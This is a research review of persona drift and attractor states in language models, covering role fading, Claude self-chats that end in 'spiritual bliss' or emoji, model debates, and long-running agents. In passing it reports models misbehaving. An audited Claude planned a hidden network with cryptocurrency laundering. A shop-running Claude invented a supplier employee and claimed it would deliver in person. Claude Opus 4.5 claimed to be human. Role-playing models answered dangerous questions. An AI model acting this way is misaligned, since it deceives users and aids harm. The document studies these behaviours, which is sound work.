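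Ding and colleagues could mostly reverse the change with a single insertion of about 78 tokens. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, gave an example of a plain answer, and included scripted replies in which the assistant acknowledged both messages. The change in the model's manner was therefore not permanent, even after thousands of steps. But telling a model that it has no preferences nearly dictates its answer about programming languages, and the researchers think the insertion works as a general reset rather than a cure for drift.

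### Assigned roles that fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found that models told to play a character moved away from it as the conversation went on, which suggests that departures from the Assistant do not always grow. They gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user asked interview questions, such as what the character's favourite book was. In others, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe.

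In both kinds of conversation, the models gradually stopped sounding like their characters, especially when the requests were practical. Each model's answers to a personality questionnaire came to fit the character less and to resemble more closely the answers it gave with no assigned role. The models in character were at first more willing than the default Assistant to answer dangerous questions, but they refused more of them as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially gave an in-character answer to a question about causing a painful death, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds.

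The user's messages came from a fixed list, so they did not depend on the model's replies. This avoids a problem in Lu and colleagues' regression, where one reply could affect the next through the user's message. Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost some. The conversations fitted well within the models' context windows, so the role instruction was still in the input.

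These results contradict the general claim that any departure from the Assistant reinforces itself, but the model's earlier replies may still have had an effect. Suppose the model answers a request for a recipe in its ordinary voice, with only a token remark about blood. That answer is a slip from the role the developers assigned, and it is also evidence that the Assistant is speaking, so the next answer may be plainer still. Self-conditioning could therefore help the Assistant return. This would fit the greater loss of the role in practical conversations, where requests more often call for an ordinary answer. But practical requests could also draw out the ordinary voice directly, whatever the model had written before.

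Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* provides a partial test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Judges rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54, and the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. If dilution were the whole explanation, repeating the full description just before a reply should largely restore the role. When the researchers did this three times during the conversation, the role still faded, with a final score of 13.2.

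The software removed each reminder after one reply, but each of the judges' ratings covered two of the student's replies, so the reminder's immediate effect was probably stronger than the final score suggests. On average, the score rose by 0.8 points between ratings when there was a reminder and fell by 5.2 when there wasn't. The description of the character clearly had more influence when it was recent, but repeating it mostly stopped the decline rather than returning the student to the original level. The earlier, milder replies could have held the score down. The topic could have too, since a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again.

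Specific instructions worked better. In another condition, a monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with the opening of the conversation and wrote a short correction when, for example, a symptom had become too weak. The final score in this condition was 18.9. The corrections specified what to change, so they may have overcome the influence of the model's recent replies, or they may just have been clearer requests.

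An experimenter could help decide between these explanations by injecting different histories into the conversation. The questions would be the fixed ones that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, and the replies would be either the model's own, in which the role fades, or ones that stay fully in character. If the model kept the role only after the in-character replies, its own earlier replies would be part of the reason the role fades.

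## Models left to continue without a person

A person who gets a strange reply will often object, change the subject or set a new task, and any of these can bring the model back to its usual behaviour. Nobody does this when researchers connect two copies of a model to each other, or when an agent works alone for hours. Models have also written most of the history in these settings, so if self-conditioning makes departures from usual behaviour grow, the effect should be easiest to see here.

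In a self-chat, two copies of a model talk to each other, and the software passes each copy's replies to the other as user messages. No person takes part, but each copy is still influenced by the user messages, as well as by its own earlier replies. If one copy thanks the other, the second may thank it back because it is answering a grateful user, because its own earlier replies were grateful, or both. A self-chat shows how a model behaves when both influences push the same way, but not how much each contributes.

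Researchers were already using this method to study drift in 2024. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Also in 2024, Choi and colleagues reported that larger models shifted more than smaller ones. This resembles the running-sum result, where larger models were also more sensitive to their past errors, but the models studied in 2024 are now old.

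### From consciousness to silence

The best-known self-chats come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes tests of the model before its release. Researchers connected two copies and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

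Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. Ko and Geiping apply the 90 per cent figure to the whole progression, but in the system card it covers only the turn to the topic of consciousness. Anthropic says that "most" conversations reached the later spiritual stage.

When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before the spiritual stage. The spiritual stage may therefore depend on the copies having to continue after they had nothing left to say.

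The state also appeared in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, including some harmful tasks. The model reached it within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of these tests. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a hidden network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops. Many turns later, it was writing short lines about emptiness and a gateless gate, so harmful replies do not always lead to more harmful ones.

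Anthropic repeated the open-ended experiment with several newer models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), again using 200 conversations of 30 turns per model.

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

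The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness also became a less common main subject, falling from 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5 per cent of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Whether a model drifts into spiritual bliss after reading enough of its own text therefore depends on how developers trained it, although the comparison does not show which change in training removed the blissful ending.

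### Endpoints that differ by model

An attractor here is a pattern that conversations from different starting points converge on. To look for attractors outside open-ended chat, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They used seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and paired models both with copies of themselves and with other models. Claude Opus 4.5 also debated itself, but only for ten turns. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected how a model argued more than the topic itself.

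Debates between copies of the same model began in roughly the same region for every model, then moved toward a different area for each one. The same happened when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, so the opposing roles did not cause the pattern. When the researchers repeated selected debates three times, the repeats ended in similar places.

To check that these areas were separate, Ko and Geiping computed a score for each model:

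S = (mean squared distance from its endpoints to those of the nearest other model) / (mean squared distance from its endpoints to their own centre)

The eight scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers treat any value above one as a sign of separation. However, the formula nearly guarantees a score above one, because the distance in the numerator already includes the spread of both models' endpoints. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score exactly 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own way of ending a debate, but they don't show whether the debates would have stayed at those endpoints for another hundred turns.

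When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Some of this may be because both speakers in a debate respond to the same arguments. But the models also picked up each other's habits, according to another model that rated every reply for traits such as flattery and comments about the conversation itself. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with their own copies. Haiku moved least toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

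A partner's messages can change how a model writes, so in self-chats, where the partner is a copy of the model, some of the drift must be a response to what the "user" wrote.

After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the models how strongly they supported the statement. Copies without assigned sides settled at a level of support typical of the model and did not become steadily more extreme. A model's own text can thus keep it near a certain position without pushing it further. The starting point sometimes still matters. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, which Ko and Geiping cite, found clusters in DeepSeek-V3's output that could be predicted from the conversations it received.

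### Small habits that build up

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander suggests that the blissful endings come from a small bias that accumulates, though he calls this "just a theory". It is an alternative to reading them as the Assistant persona giving way to another character. He describes people asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image hundreds of times, feeding each result back in. A bias too small to notice in a single image accumulated until the people pictured became caricatures. Alexander suggests that training for warmth, curiosity and open-mindedness left Claude with a similarly slight tendency to talk about consciousness and spirituality. This tendency wouldn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it would build up when two copies talked without a task.

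A simple equation shows how a small bias could have such a large effect. Let x_t measure how spiritual the reply at turn t is, and suppose that

x_{t+1} = λx_t + b

Here b is the small push that training gives to every reply, and λ, a number between zero and one, is the share of the previous level that carries over. From any starting value, x approaches b/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, x settles at twice b, which a reader might never notice. If λ is 0.95, x settles at 20 times b and gets almost four fifths of the way there in 30 turns. A person who keeps bringing up other subjects would lower λ. The numbers are invented, but the equation produces an attractor without any change in who is speaking.

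When two copies of a chat model talk to each other, their average behaviour across conversations also drifts. This would not happen if the model predicted both sides of the conversation correctly. It probably mispredicts the user's side, because it expects the user to write like a person and instead receives messages from another assistant.

If Alexander is right, the end states should reflect each model's ordinary habits. The informal experiments in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* largely fit this prediction. The author connected copies of many models for 30 turns, using five open-ended prompts and the instruction to be a helpful assistant. GPT-5.2 kept designing and revising frameworks. When the author forbade frameworks, numbered versions and decision trees, the copies began by chatting about why busy days feel alike, but by turn 22 they had still produced a branching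 decision system. In another conversation, about climbing, two copies refined a sentence about how gyms grade their routes until they were repeatedly sending each other "Grades are local". A helpful assistant should refine drafts, but nobody in this conversation said that the draft was good enough.

The post favours another theory, which is that the effects of post-training wear off when a model talks to itself for a long time, and it goes back to behaving like a base model. To investigate, the author ran the same experiment on OLMo, whose developers publish versions saved at different stages of training. Early in post-training, copies of OLMo repeated safety advice followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. Later in training, they sent identical paragraphs back and forth. After 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in short meditative phrases.

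In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the author says that the early versions resembled a base model, repeating many tokens, and that the end states grew more coherent with training. Verbatim loops do look like the copying that base models are prone to. But if the end states came from post-training wearing off, it is unclear why more post-training would change them from postscripts to meditation. A commenter pointed out that small local biases could be enough to carry a conversation into such a state. The experiment can't show which theory is right, because it had only five conversations per version and the finished OLMo models had no single end state. Some end states may not involve a character at all. Ko and Geiping cite evidence that a model asked to paraphrase a text repeatedly ends up alternating between two versions of it.

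Exaggerated habits seem the better explanation for the Claude and GPT-5.2 conversations, because the endings differ between models and changed from one generation of Claude to the next. Anthropic says it is unclear whether such differences amount to personalities or to "trained stylistic tendencies".

Exaggeration and departure can also happen together. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about the nature of AI moved three models' activations away from the Assistant, so a trained interest in the subject could start a drift that ends far from the Assistant. Ko and Geiping compared debates with one another, not with a model's default behaviour, so their measurements do not show how far each endpoint is from the Assistant. Tracking a self-chat along the Assistant Axis would measure that distance.

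Under either reading, these conversations are weak evidence that one bad reply leads to another. The copies of Claude Opus 4 began with friendly, curious messages that suit the Assistant, so their later strange replies did not build on an error or out-of-character remark at the start.

### A user who only says "hi"

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who sent "hi" repeatedly. The model spent about seven turns acknowledging the repetition. It then began a project, such as a story, a newsletter or a series of facts about numbers, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, it wrote an epic about 11 animals who set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

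This set-up avoids a problem with self-chats, because the user's message never changes and so can't carry anything from the model's last reply back to it. The animals and their adventures can only have come from the model's own earlier text. It is less clear that the earlier text also caused the growing elaboration, since a fiftieth identical message is stranger than a fifth and might prompt a grander answer by itself. An experimenter could check by replacing the first 49 replies with plain greetings of the same length and seeing what the model writes next.

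The story is a clear case of self-conditioning, but it is also what a reader would want from a storyteller. The model kept its characters consistent and stayed playful and friendly.

### A shop, a vending machine and a video game

In more worrying episodes, agents working for long periods misread something or expressed distress, and further trouble followed. As with the annotated agent failures, this order of events does not establish that the earlier output caused the later one.

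In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course, for example after it misread a delivery schedule, and the models rarely recovered. The failures showed no clear relation to when the context window filled up, which makes a full window an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out other effects of length. Some of the later trouble may also come from a single error, since an agent that wrongly believes its stock has arrived can make a series of bad decisions based on that belief.

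In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small real shop. Marks and colleagues recount that the model told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic also reported that the day before, the model had described a conversation with a non-existent employee of its supplier, and that it was unclear why the episode happened or how the model recovered. Marks and colleagues attribute the delivery claim to pre-training, where most of the personas a model learns are human, so it sometimes plays the Assistant as a human too. This would explain the claim even if the model had made no earlier mistake. The episode was not an experiment, and it does not rule out a full context window as a cause. Staff and customers were also writing to the model throughout, so it wasn't working without people.

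In one of the self-chats from the attractor post, Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. The author continued the transcript and asked, "so you were a human all along?", and the model said yes. But when the author told it to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said Claude. A commenter noticed that the original claim followed a label that normally marks the human's turn, so the model may have lost track of whose turn it was writing. The false claim probably influenced the model's first answer, although the question was also leading.

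Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and according to Marks and colleagues, this appeared to go along with worse reasoning and decisions. They give it as an example of a model writing as a person in the same position might. That would explain why the panic appears, but not whether it harms the model's play. Being close to losing could both prompt anxious text and make good moves harder to find. A full context window could also explain the association. To test whether the panicked text itself harms play, someone could save the game when the panic appears, replace the text with calm notes of the same length and content, and compare the moves that follow.
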